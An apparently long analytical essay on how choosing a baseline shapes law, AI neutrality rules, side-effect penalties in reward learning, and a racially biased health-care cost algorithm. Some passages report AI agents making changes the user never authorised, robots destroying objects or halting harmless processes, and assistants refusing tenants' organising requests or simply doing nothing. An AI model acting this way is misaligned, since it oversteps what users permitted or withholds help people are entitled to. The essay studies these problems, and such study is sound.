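Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer, had worked this argument out in detail decades earlier. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviewed a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted government to protect property, enforce contracts and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. Carver thought that a government protecting property was only preventing force against owners. Hale pointed out that the law also stops people who use no force, such as someone who quietly picks up another person's bag of peanuts. A customer who pays five cents for the peanuts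 is buying the owner's permission to ignore that prohibition.

Hale then considered a person who owns nothing and does not want to work for anyone:

1. This person has to eat, but all the food in the community belongs to somebody, and the law forbids taking it without the owner's consent.
2. They could grow food, but the land also has owners.
3. They could make goods to sell, but that takes equipment, which they may use only on its owner's terms.
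4. They therefore have to earn wages, and the law of property, as much as hunger, sends them to an employer.

In Hale's account, workers can also apply pressure by withholding their labour, and an employer who raises wages to keep them is giving way to it. Hale concluded that each person's income depends on their relative power to coerce others and to resist coercion. He insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

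On this view, the state was involved in Schmitter's working week before New York limited it, because the law already protected Lochner's ownership of the ovens and the bread. The ten-hour limit changed the terms of a bargain the law had helped shape. A defender of Peckham could reply that protecting an owner against trespassers is different from telling an owner and a worker what they may agree to, and that secure property makes everyone richer in the long run. Hale's argument refutes neither point, but both are reasons for choosing a particular baseline, and someone who gives them is no longer claiming that the baseline is neutral.

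### The chambermaid's $2.50

The Court changed its baseline in 1937. Elsie Parrish was a hotel chambermaid in Washington State, which had set a minimum wage for women of $14.50 for a 48-hour week. According to EBSCO's *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish*, she earned 25 cents an hour, which comes to $12 for the same week. She and her husband sued for the difference.

The hotel relied on *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, a 1923 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia. The majority in *Adkins* reasoned that such a law forced employers to support needy workers whose poverty the employers had not caused. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for a five-to-four majority in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish*, made the opposite argument. When wages don't cover the bare cost of living, he argued, taxpayers make up the rest, which amounts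 to "a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

The hotel paid Parrish $2.50 a week less than the law required. Who seemed to be receiving a favour depended on the baseline. If the baseline was the market wage, the law took that money from the hotel and gave it to her, but if it was the cost of living, the hotel had been taking the money from the public.

Hughes offered the subsidy argument as an additional reason. His main reasons were that the Constitution protects liberty without mentioning freedom of contract, and that courts should defer to a legislature's reasonable judgement. He also left another baseline in place by relying on a 1908 ruling that women's physical structure and role as mothers put them at a disadvantage. The decision that helped Parrish therefore also treated women as a class that needed special protection.

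### Bernstein's objection

David Bernstein, a legal historian, thinks Sunstein misdescribed the judges. In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein (2003) attributes three historical claims to Sunstein's *Lochner's Legacy*: that the Court saw the common law as part of nature, that it tried to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and that it abandoned *Lochner* because it realised it had chosen the wrong baseline. Bernstein calls all three "demonstrably incorrect". In *Lochner Era Revisionism, Revised*, he argues that the judges were protecting rights that they considered fundamental and found in Anglo-American history.

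The origins of the bakery law also complicate a story of rich employers and poor workers. Bernstein (2005), in *Lochner v. New York*, describes a campaign for the law by a union whose members were mostly of German descent. By the mid-1890s, bakers in large, modern bakeries rarely worked more than ten hours a day. They feared competition from basement bakeries, where Italian, French and Jewish immigrants often worked far longer. The union's newspaper complained about cheap foreign labour, and one state factory inspector wrote that cleanliness was "entirely foreign" to Jewish and Italian bakers. Many owners of large bakeries were happy for the state to hold their rivals to a standard they already met. The legislature passed the law unanimously in 1895. Henry Weismann, who had led the campaign, later became a bakery owner himself and helped argue Lochner's side in the Supreme Court.

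So the limit may have protected established bakers against newcomers, in which case the justices who struck it down helped some of the poorest people in the trade to keep competing. But those people also worked the longest hours. Bernstein accepts that conditions in the basements were bad. Inspectors found rats, open sewers and bakers who slept beside the ovens, and 46 per cent of the state's bakers lived where they worked. It is hard to know whether basement bakers wanted a shorter day or feared losing their jobs, since few of them belonged to the union and most surviving accounts of them come from other people.

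Damon Root defends the decision in Reason's *Lochner and Liberty*, noting that Peckham left the law's sanitary rules standing, including those on drainage, washrooms and ceiling heights, and that in 1908 the Court unanimously upheld a ten-hour limit for women in laundries. This counts against the strongest version of Sunstein's thesis, because a court determined to protect existing holdings would also have objected to making owners pay for new drains.

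In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) concedes that *Lochner's Legacy* was not a work of legal history and calls Bernstein's article extremely valuable. But he maintains that Bernstein says too little about how the Court understood the police power, and that the Court's narrow view of that power was closely connected with its use of the common law as a baseline. Peckham's opinion is compatible with both accounts. He never calls property or contract natural in it, but he treats the private bargain as the starting point throughout.

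Even if Bernstein is right that the judges knew people had made the common law, they still needed a baseline, because nobody can call a statute an interference without saying what it interferes with. On Bernstein's account, they chose theirs because they held freedom of contract to be a fundamental right. Others could examine that reason, as Holmes and Harlan did, and accept or reject it. Sunstein's point that the judges needed a baseline is a matter of logic, so no discovery about what Peckham believed could overturn it. It shows that Peckham had to defend his baseline, but not that he chose the wrong one.

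### Which day counts

Judges face the problem more openly when they issue preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that bind the parties until trial. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court wrote that the purpose of these orders is merely to preserve the parties' relative positions. Yet the injunction in that case had made the university pay for a deaf student's sign-language interpreter after it had refused.

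Courts that want to preserve the status quo have to choose a date for it. Many courts define it as the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute began. If they always used the day of the lawsuit, a developer could knock down a disputed building just before the case was filed and then ask the judge to preserve the empty lot.

Suppose the board in the tenant's building ignored its ten-night limit on guests for years. On 1 June it begins fining residents, and on 1 July the tenant sues. She asks the judge to stop the fines until trial, while the board asks for an order holding her to ten nights. If the status quo is the situation on 1 July, the fines continue and her partner stays away. If it is the last uncontested state, the judge looks back to May, when nobody paid fines, and orders the board to stop. The board can still object that nobody contested the written rule until she sued,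 so the second definition narrows the choice of date but doesn't settle it.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar point in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), a dispute over whether Idaho could enforce a new law while a challenge to it went ahead. The status quo might mean the situation before the state enacted the law, after enactment but before any court ruled, or after a lower court blocked it. Kavanaugh saw no good general way to choose among the three.

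A federal appeals court had suggested a better approach in *Canal Authority v. Callaway* (1974), a case about an unfinished canal in Florida. It held that judges should focus on preventing irreparable injury, and that they may need to change the existing situation when it is causing such an injury. In the tenant's case, the board could refund wrongly collected fines, but nobody could give her back the months apart from her partner. If the court lets him stay and she later loses, the harm to the building will have been some extra noise and hot water use. The judge therefore has a reason to stop the fines without deciding whether May or July was normal. A cautious AI could use the same test, provided that it counts the harm from inaction as well as from action.

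### Rules that require neutral AI

Governments and developers now ask for neutrality from AI systems, and they too have to decide what to measure it against. (Programmers who penalise a machine for side effects face a version of the same problem in code.)

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

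The order's baseline is the factual record plus whatever a model produces when its developer doesn't adjust it for ideological reasons. The factual record works well as a baseline for one of the order's own examples, an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders, because historians know what figures like George Washington looked like. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and it names no comparable doctrine from the right. It says this ideology includes the manipulation of racial or sexual representation and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

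Requests for a typical person are harder than requests for Washington. For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg tested the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that women made up about 3 per cent of its pictures of judges. About 34 per cent of American judges were women, and women are roughly half the population. Raising the figure to 34 per cent manipulates representation if the baseline is the unadjusted model, but corrects an error if the baseline is the judiciary. A figure of 50 per cent would depart from both baselines, though some people would defend it as a picture of who ought to be able to become a judge. A rule against intentional adjustment, read strictly, favours the 3 per cent because nobody intended it, while the order's demand for accuracy supports 34 per cent.

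In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mostly on paperwork. Vendors supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, user instructions and a way to report bad answers, and agencies can ask for more, including bias test results. In daily use, the baseline is therefore largely the vendor's own account of its model, which an official can check more easily than neutrality.

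Developers have also written their own tests. OpenAI publicly instructs its models to be objective by default, and its *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults, such as dismissing the user's view, covering only one side, or stating a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. The test's baseline is an answer with none of the five faults, and OpenAI's staff decided what counted as a fault.

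*Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) used symmetry as its baseline. Anthropic's researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue that the Democrats' approach to health care is better and one to argue that the Republicans' approach is better. A Claude model then judged whether both requests in each pair got equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4.

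Symmetry is easier to check than objectivity, but the result depends on which two sides the test compares. Pairs drawn from the two main American parties leave out positions that neither party holds, and they would fit a country with six parties poorly. Equal treatment can also favour whoever already has what they want. If an agent refuses to help the tenant repeal the guest limit and also refuses to help an owner tighten it, it has treated them identically, but the limit stays at ten nights. Partly for this reason, Anthropic counts refusals separately, so such an agent would look even-handed on one measure and unhelpful on another.

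### Left of which centre?

Most studies have found that AI systems' political answers lean left, though one might expect conservative answers if the systems simply favoured the established order. In *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI* (2023), Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT 630 political statements, many of them from German and Dutch websites that help voters choose a party. Its answers were environmentalist and left-libertarian, supporting taxes on flights and restrictions on rent increases. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of centre.

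Questionnaires are a crude measure, however. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models answer differently when they can reply freely than when they must choose from fixed options. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided this problem in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025) by having about 10,000 Americans judge models' written answers on 30 topics. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant in most of the leading models, and simply instructing the models to be neutral reduced it. Developers have since replaced the models tested in these studies, but the results are similar enough to rule out the idea that AI systems inherently take the conservative side.

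Calling a model "left of centre" also requires a baseline. German law already restricts rent increases in many cities, so a model that endorses such limits is defending existing policy in Berlin but proposing a reform in most of Texas. The centre can also be defined by the average citizen's views. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Such people often support reform, but many also hold comfortable positions in existing institutions. A model whose answers reflect their views might favour a higher minimum wage but still be wary of strikes.

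A model's answers about a policy may also differ from the help it gives someone who wants to change it. An assistant might agree that tenants should have a vote on the building's board, but decline to write to forty households and organise a campaign for that vote because the letters could cause conflict. The owners would keep control of the board, even though a test of political opinions would place the assistant on the left.

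## Reading human preferences from the state of the world: Chesterton's fence as an algorithm

Judges can argue about the baseline case by case, but programmers have to build one into a machine before it starts work. They often train a robot with a reward function, a formula that scores each situation, and the robot learns which actions bring the highest score. Damage to anything the formula leaves out does not lower the score, so the robot does not learn to avoid it. A programmer who rewards a robot for reaching a door also has to list everything it should not do on the way, and that list is much longer than the description of the task.

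Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed that a robot could infer people's unstated preferences from the state of their surroundings. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the shortest path. She has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't mind breaking the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. The robot can infer that she wants it intact and go around it. Chesterton wanted reformers to find out why a fence was there before removing it, and this robot tries to infer the reason for leaving the vase alone from the fact that it is still intact.

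### From an intact vase to a preference

The inference depends on how likely an intact vase would be under different guesses about Alice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice would have walked through the vase and broken it 80 per cent of the time if she didn't care about vases, and broken it by accident 1 per cent of the time if she did. The probability of an intact vase is then 0.20 if she doesn't care and 0.99 if she does, which favours "she cares" by about five to one. The carpet is much weaker evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

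In general form, the calculation is:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, θ is a candidate reward (a set of weights on features such as the number of broken vases), and τ is one possible history of Alice's movements. The sum covers every history that ends in s₀. The algorithm, which Shah and colleagues call Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the θ that makes the observed room most likely:

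1. Start with a guess at θ and compute how Alice would behave if it were right. The model assumes that she nearly always picks the better action when much is at stake and acts almost at random when little is.
2. Go through the histories that could have led to the observed room, weighting each by its probability under the guess.
3. Compare the features in those histories with the features the guess predicts. If the guess is that Alice likes broken vases, it predicts breakages that the histories don't contain, so lower the weight on broken vases.
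4. Repeat until further adjustments stop improving the fit.
5. Combine the result with the programmer's instructions: θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where λ sets how much the instructions count.

The programmer also has to tell the robot how the world works (vases break but don't mend) and which features to consider. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and present the work as a demonstration of the idea.

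### Trains, apples and a distant vase

They tested the algorithm in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, and compared it with robots that lost points for changing things. In the room with the vase, both kinds of robot went around it. Another room had a toy train running on a track. A robot that lost points for any departure from the room's starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. The robot using the new algorithm let the train run, since the train's position revealed nothing about Alice.

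The algorithm could also continue work Alice had begun. From two apples in a basket, it inferred that she wanted apples and went on picking them. In another world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot put the remaining battery in the train when needed. The robots that avoided change counted battery use as a side effect. Even so, Shah and colleagues expect that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping the world close to how the robot found it. A robot following only that reward would often do nothing.

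The algorithm failed when the vase was on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a chance to break the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the researchers left Alice's starting point uncertain, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been in the room. A longer assumed past raised its confidence that she valued the vase but lowered its estimate of how much she cared about apples, since two apples in a hundred steps suggests indifference. The algorithm treats effort as a sign of caring, so it can underrate the wishes of people who lack the time or means to act on them. It also assumes that Alice had finished her plans when the robot arrived, so a robot that arrived the day before she moved house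 might infer that she likes having cardboard boxes in the hall.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method to simulated robot bodies, which have too many possible histories to list. Their algorithm samples plausible pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state, then simulates forwards from where those pasts began, and adjusts the reward until the forward and backward simulations match. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned to make the cheetah balance in much the same way, though the cheetah sometimes fell over.

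They also tried a cruder method that ignored the past and kept the body looking like the snapshot. Given one snapshot of a cheetah running backwards, the crude method scored 12,443 and the full method 5,730, compared with 13,361 for the expert program that had produced the snapshot. On balancing a pole, the crude method scored 6 and the full method 303, compared with 1,000 for the expert. Copying the present seems to work when a snapshot captures the whole goal, and to fail when the goal needs constant correction. Burke's institutions are closer to the second case, because they last through people's continual repairs.

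### One fence and eleven people

Unlike a simulated cheetah, which has one controller, a village has many people, some with more power than others. In this invented example, a landowner has fenced off a common where ten villagers used to graze their cows. All ten objected, but the magistrate sided with the landowner. A robot then arrives with no information about this history and sees only the fence.

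Suppose the robot's model contains one human, who controls the world. The fence would be standing with probability 0.94 if that human wanted it and 0.06 if not. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.06) = 94 per cent confident on seeing the fence that the human wants it. Since the model contains nobody else, the robot uses the same estimate for what the village wants. If a villager asks it to make a gap for a cow, it will count the gap as damage.

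Now suppose the model has two parties, the landowner and the villagers as a bloc. Each party wants the fence or wants it gone, and the landowner has most of the power. The table gives the probability that the fence is standing in each case.

| | Villagers want the fence | Villagers want it gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Landowner wants the fence** | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| **Landowner wants it gone** | 0.10 | 0.02 |

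If all four cases are equally likely at first, the probability that the landowner wants the fence is (0.98 + 0.90) / 2.00, or 94 per cent, as before. The probability that the villagers want it is (0.98 + 0.10) / 2.00, or 54 per cent, barely above the robot's initial 50 per cent. The robot can infer a lot from the fence about what the landowner wants, because the landowner could remove it, but almost nothing about the villagers, who couldn't. It still doesn't know that the villagers object, but it now has a reason to ask them.

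The two models diverge further as the fence ages. Suppose a single human who wanted it gone would have an even chance of removing it in any year. Each year that it stands then doubles the odds that the human wants it, and after ten years they are about a thousand to one. But villagers who want the fence gone and face prosecution for touching it will leave it alone every year. If they do cut the wire each spring and the landowner mends it, a robot using the one-human model will mistake the repairs for further evidence that people value the fence.

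Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that in any realistic setting many people shape the world at once and constrain one another, so the problem will probably need new algorithms. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) helps describe what goes wrong. It treats the state of the world as one of several kinds of human feedback, and interprets each kind as a choice from a set of options. The villagers never had the option of an open common, so the fence cannot count as their choice.

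Researchers have since worked on inferring the goals of several agents together. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) models a group that acts to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and suggests that such methods can reveal who leads the group. Suppose a fence is worth +5 to the landowner and −2 to each of ten villagers. With a weight of 0.90 for the landowner and 0.01 for each villager, the total is 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3, so the fence goes up. If everyone has a weight of 1, the total is 5 − 20 = −15. The weights that best predict the village's behaviour measure power, so a robot that used them to decide how to help would mostly help the landowner.

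Those weights are also hard to recover from a single observation, because a fence looks the same whether the villagers don't mind it or are powerless to remove it. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) finds a related difficulty with agents in equilibrium, where none could do better by changing course alone. Observing a single equilibrium is often not enough to determine what the agents want. A robot in the village could learn more from old petitions and court records, or from talking to the villagers.

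### Three ways to measure change

Other researchers have tried to limit a robot's side effects without inferring anyone's preferences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. With a suitable β, the robot will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines.

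The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot began work. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish toward a hungry customer. With two of the three versions of d tested, the robot took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would be irreversible.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. Using this baseline stopped the robot from interfering with the sushi. But a robot that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt often put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

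*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and avoided both problems. The paper also identifies the assumption behind each baseline. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suits people, while the inaction baseline assumes that existing processes will make it suit them. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes, including people's responses to the robot, will keep doing so.

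When a society is already changing, each baseline protects something different. Suppose the robot starts work on Sunday, and on Monday a court rules for the villagers, who begin pulling up the fence posts.

| Baseline | What it protects | Effect on the common |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The arrangements in force on Sunday | The robot has a reason to put the posts back |
| Inaction from the start | The course events would have taken without the robot | The robot leaves the villagers alone, but had the landowner been winning, it would have left the landowner alone |
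| Stepwise inaction | The course events are taking now, including the results of the robot's earlier actions | If the robot built part of the fence last week, removing that part now counts as a change |

Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah and colleagues' method to interfere with changes in the environment, because it starts from the world as the robot finds it. The toy train example partly answers this concern, since the robot let the train run. But the programmers had told the robot how the train moved, and nobody can tell an AI in the same way how a land reform will unfold.

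The choice of d also affects whom the penalty protects. One version measures how much harder it has become for the robot to reach other states, so it penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. The robot receives only a small penalty for building the fence if it can open the gate or take the fence down again, even though the fence shuts out ten people.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace these penalties to an assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. They point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline can also discourage cleaning up. If a robot opens the front door and the wind will then knock over a vase, the robot is penalised when it opens the door and gains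 nothing by closing it. Penalties on all change also discourage good surprises, such as a chemical plant's controller finding a free way to capture carbon dioxide.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) accepts that doing nothing can have bad outcomes but does not count them as side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. It leaves the choice of baseline to future work. Excluding these outcomes is reasonable for a cleaning robot, which isn't to blame for the landowner's fence, but less reasonable for an assistant that the villagers have asked for help, because it would never be penalized for refusing them.

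More recent work has kept much of this framework. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because inaction then carries no penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent is running, which yields guarantees about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This helps determine how cautious an agent should be, but someone still has to choose the baseline action and decide which outcomes are undesirable, and the landowner and the villagers would choose differently.

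### Solutions approved in the past

A designer can also have an AI learn from a record of official decisions instead of the state of the world. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that all autonomous AI systems respect negative human rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from interference. An action complies if a designated system of courts or similar bodies would judge that it does, and the AI learns to predict those judgements. They add that an AI should generally prefer solutions "already used and approved in the past", or ones it has strong grounds to think permissible. Otherwise, it should take a clearly permissible alternative, which may be doing nothing, or ask a human.

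A court's approval is better evidence of what people want than a fence that is still standing, because courts hear more than one side, give reasons and can overrule themselves. But a record of approvals still depends on who had the power to approve. Between 1604 and 1914, the British Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England. It usually wanted the consent of those who owned most of the land by value, so one large owner could outweigh ten villagers. An AI that learned from this record would find thousands of approvals for enclosing land and very few for removing fences.

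Bajgar and Horenovsky know that past judgements contain the biases of their time, so they want later decisions to override obsolete ones to keep AI from preserving nineteenth-century values. Their rule also leaves the villagers many ways to seek change, because people have written petitions and brought lawsuits for centuries and an AI could help with both.

It works less well while the law is unsettled. If human rights seem to conflict with a statute, the AI should seek advice or refrain from acting, and refraining leaves the fence up. Bajgar and Horenovsky also suggest that an AI could avoid anything that might count as a violation in any court within an international system. If one court then treated opening the common as an attack on property, AI systems elsewhere could be barred from helping to open one. The villagers' grazing would have similar protection only if a court recognised it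 as a right.

### What the user authorised

Tests of current AI agents often use the user's permission as the baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed in advance which changes the user had authorised and counted any others as collateral damage. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs. On ambiguous requests the rate was 38.8 per cent, although the models had instructions to ask when a request was unclear. Every model achieved the goal in at least 85 per cent of its runs, but collateral damage rates ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

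*ClashBench* (2026) uses a baseline closer to the starting state. It tests whether coding agents complete their tasks by interfering with useful programs that were already running on the same machine. Deferring to the existing programs makes sense there, because a coding agent has no authority to decide whose program takes priority.

Permission is easier to check than preference, and relying on it lets users change their own affairs as much as they like. But *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether the user authorised a step, not whether the step hurt anyone. By that measure, an agent causes no collateral damage if the landowner tells it to email the ten villagers that their cows must be off the common by Friday and it sends only those ten emails. A villager's agent does cause collateral damage if it copies in a newspaper, without being asked, when sending the villager's reply to the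 landowner.

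## A health-care algorithm that learned from past spending

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes for patients with complex illnesses, who get extra appointments and a team of nurses to coordinate their care. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The software ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients got lower scores.

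The algorithm repeated an old pattern of spending in new decisions, although nobody had designed it to be cautious or to protect existing arrangements. Some critics think most AI repeats past patterns like this, whatever its developers intend.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Companies rarely let outsiders see how such products work, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, all from one large academic hospital. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, to predict the next year's medical spending. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3 per cent of scores for the programme. It referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to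 their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that it may result from poverty,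 which makes it harder to travel or take time off work, and from mistrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor.

### What changing the target did

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in three ways, which measure different things. The best-known figure comes from a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients on either side were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. However, the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a working algorithm would need to predict.

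They then trained three algorithms of their own, which differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
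| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected. The change made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients but hardly affected how well it found those with avoidable costs.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million patients across the country. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the target combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. At the time of publication, the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, to build a better target into a later version.

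### The case that computers are conservative

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader charge decades earlier in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that computers had arrived just in time to save institutions that would otherwise have had to change. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, note that his main example was banking, which he had helped to automate. In an interview with the university's student newspaper (ben-Aaron, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, 1985), he returned to this example and called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". He said that banks had faced more cheques than their clerks could process and might have had to decentralise, but computers let them stay much as they were.

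Weizenbaum's argument depends on a guess about what would have happened without computers. Banks might have decentralised, or they might have hired more clerks and turned away small customers. Hospitals without software to ration places might likewise have paid for more nurses, or let doctors refer whichever patients they liked best.

In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green and Viljoen (2020) look instead at how computer scientists learn to think. A programmer has to define a problem by its inputs, outputs and goal, and tends to treat everything else as fixed. Green and Viljoen's example is software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Researchers describe it as a way to clarify trade-offs, such as the one between fairness and low crime. But the software is designed for courts that jail some people before trial, so abolishing pretrial detention is not among the options. Green and Viljoen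 compare this with the reasoning in *Lochner*, where they think judges applied general principles of liberty without considering working conditions. The hospital's algorithm narrowed the choice in a similar way, because it ranked patients for a fixed share of places and did not address whether there were enough.

Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, calls AI "conservative" if it maintains the existing social, political and economic order, and "radical" if it disrupts systematic inequality. Zajko, a sociologist, does not think conservatism is always harmful, since some arrangements deserve to last. He objects that developers treat it as neutral and ask only people who favor radical AI to justify their choice. He also points out that an algorithm can reproduce an injustice with perfect accuracy, as the cost predictor nearly did, so better data may not help.

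Under Zajko's definition, an algorithm can be conservative by preserving how care is distributed or by preserving the institution that provides it. Predicting cost preserved a distribution in which white patients got more care for the same illness. Predicting illness would change that distribution but preserve the institution, with its insurers, prices and limited number of places. Both designs are conservative in Zajko's sense, although a Black patient with five chronic conditions would have good reason to prefer the one that predicts illness.

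### Copying, convenience and customers

AI can preserve the status quo by reproducing past outcomes, by optimizing for whatever is easy to measure, or by serving whoever pays for it. All three contributed in the hospital case, and each needs a different remedy.

The most familiar way for an algorithm to preserve existing arrangements is to copy past decisions. An algorithm trained on a firm's past hiring decisions will favour the sort of people the firm used to hire. But Obermeyer and colleagues' three algorithms all learned from the same patients' histories and still chose noticeably different groups, so learning from the past does not by itself determine who benefits. An algorithm may still copy some past patterns even when its prediction target is well chosen. A patient who seldom sees a doctor will have few recorded diagnoses, so an algorithm that predicts diagnoses could miss that patient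 too.

Cost was also convenient because insurers already recorded it for every claim, whereas health has no single agreed measure. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they did so. A cautious AI agent that prefers familiar and approved methods would probably have chosen cost as well, and so preserved both the industry's practice and the lower spending on Black patients.

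The customers, hospitals and insurers, wanted the programme partly to save money. Total cost was a poor target even for that purpose because, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, such programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises. The algorithm trained on avoidable costs identified more of those costs than the one trained on total cost, and 50 percent more Black patients. To that extent, both the buyers and the Black patients stood to gain from a better target.

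Their interests would diverge if someone proposed a more ambitious tool. A hospital could use the same records to look for patients on whom it had spent too little, given how sick they were. Using data about past neglect to correct it is close to what Zajko means by radical design. The tool would also raise the hospital's spending, so a company might struggle to sell it. Zajko likewise observes that nobody builds virtual assistants like Alexa to help people challenge capitalism or state power.

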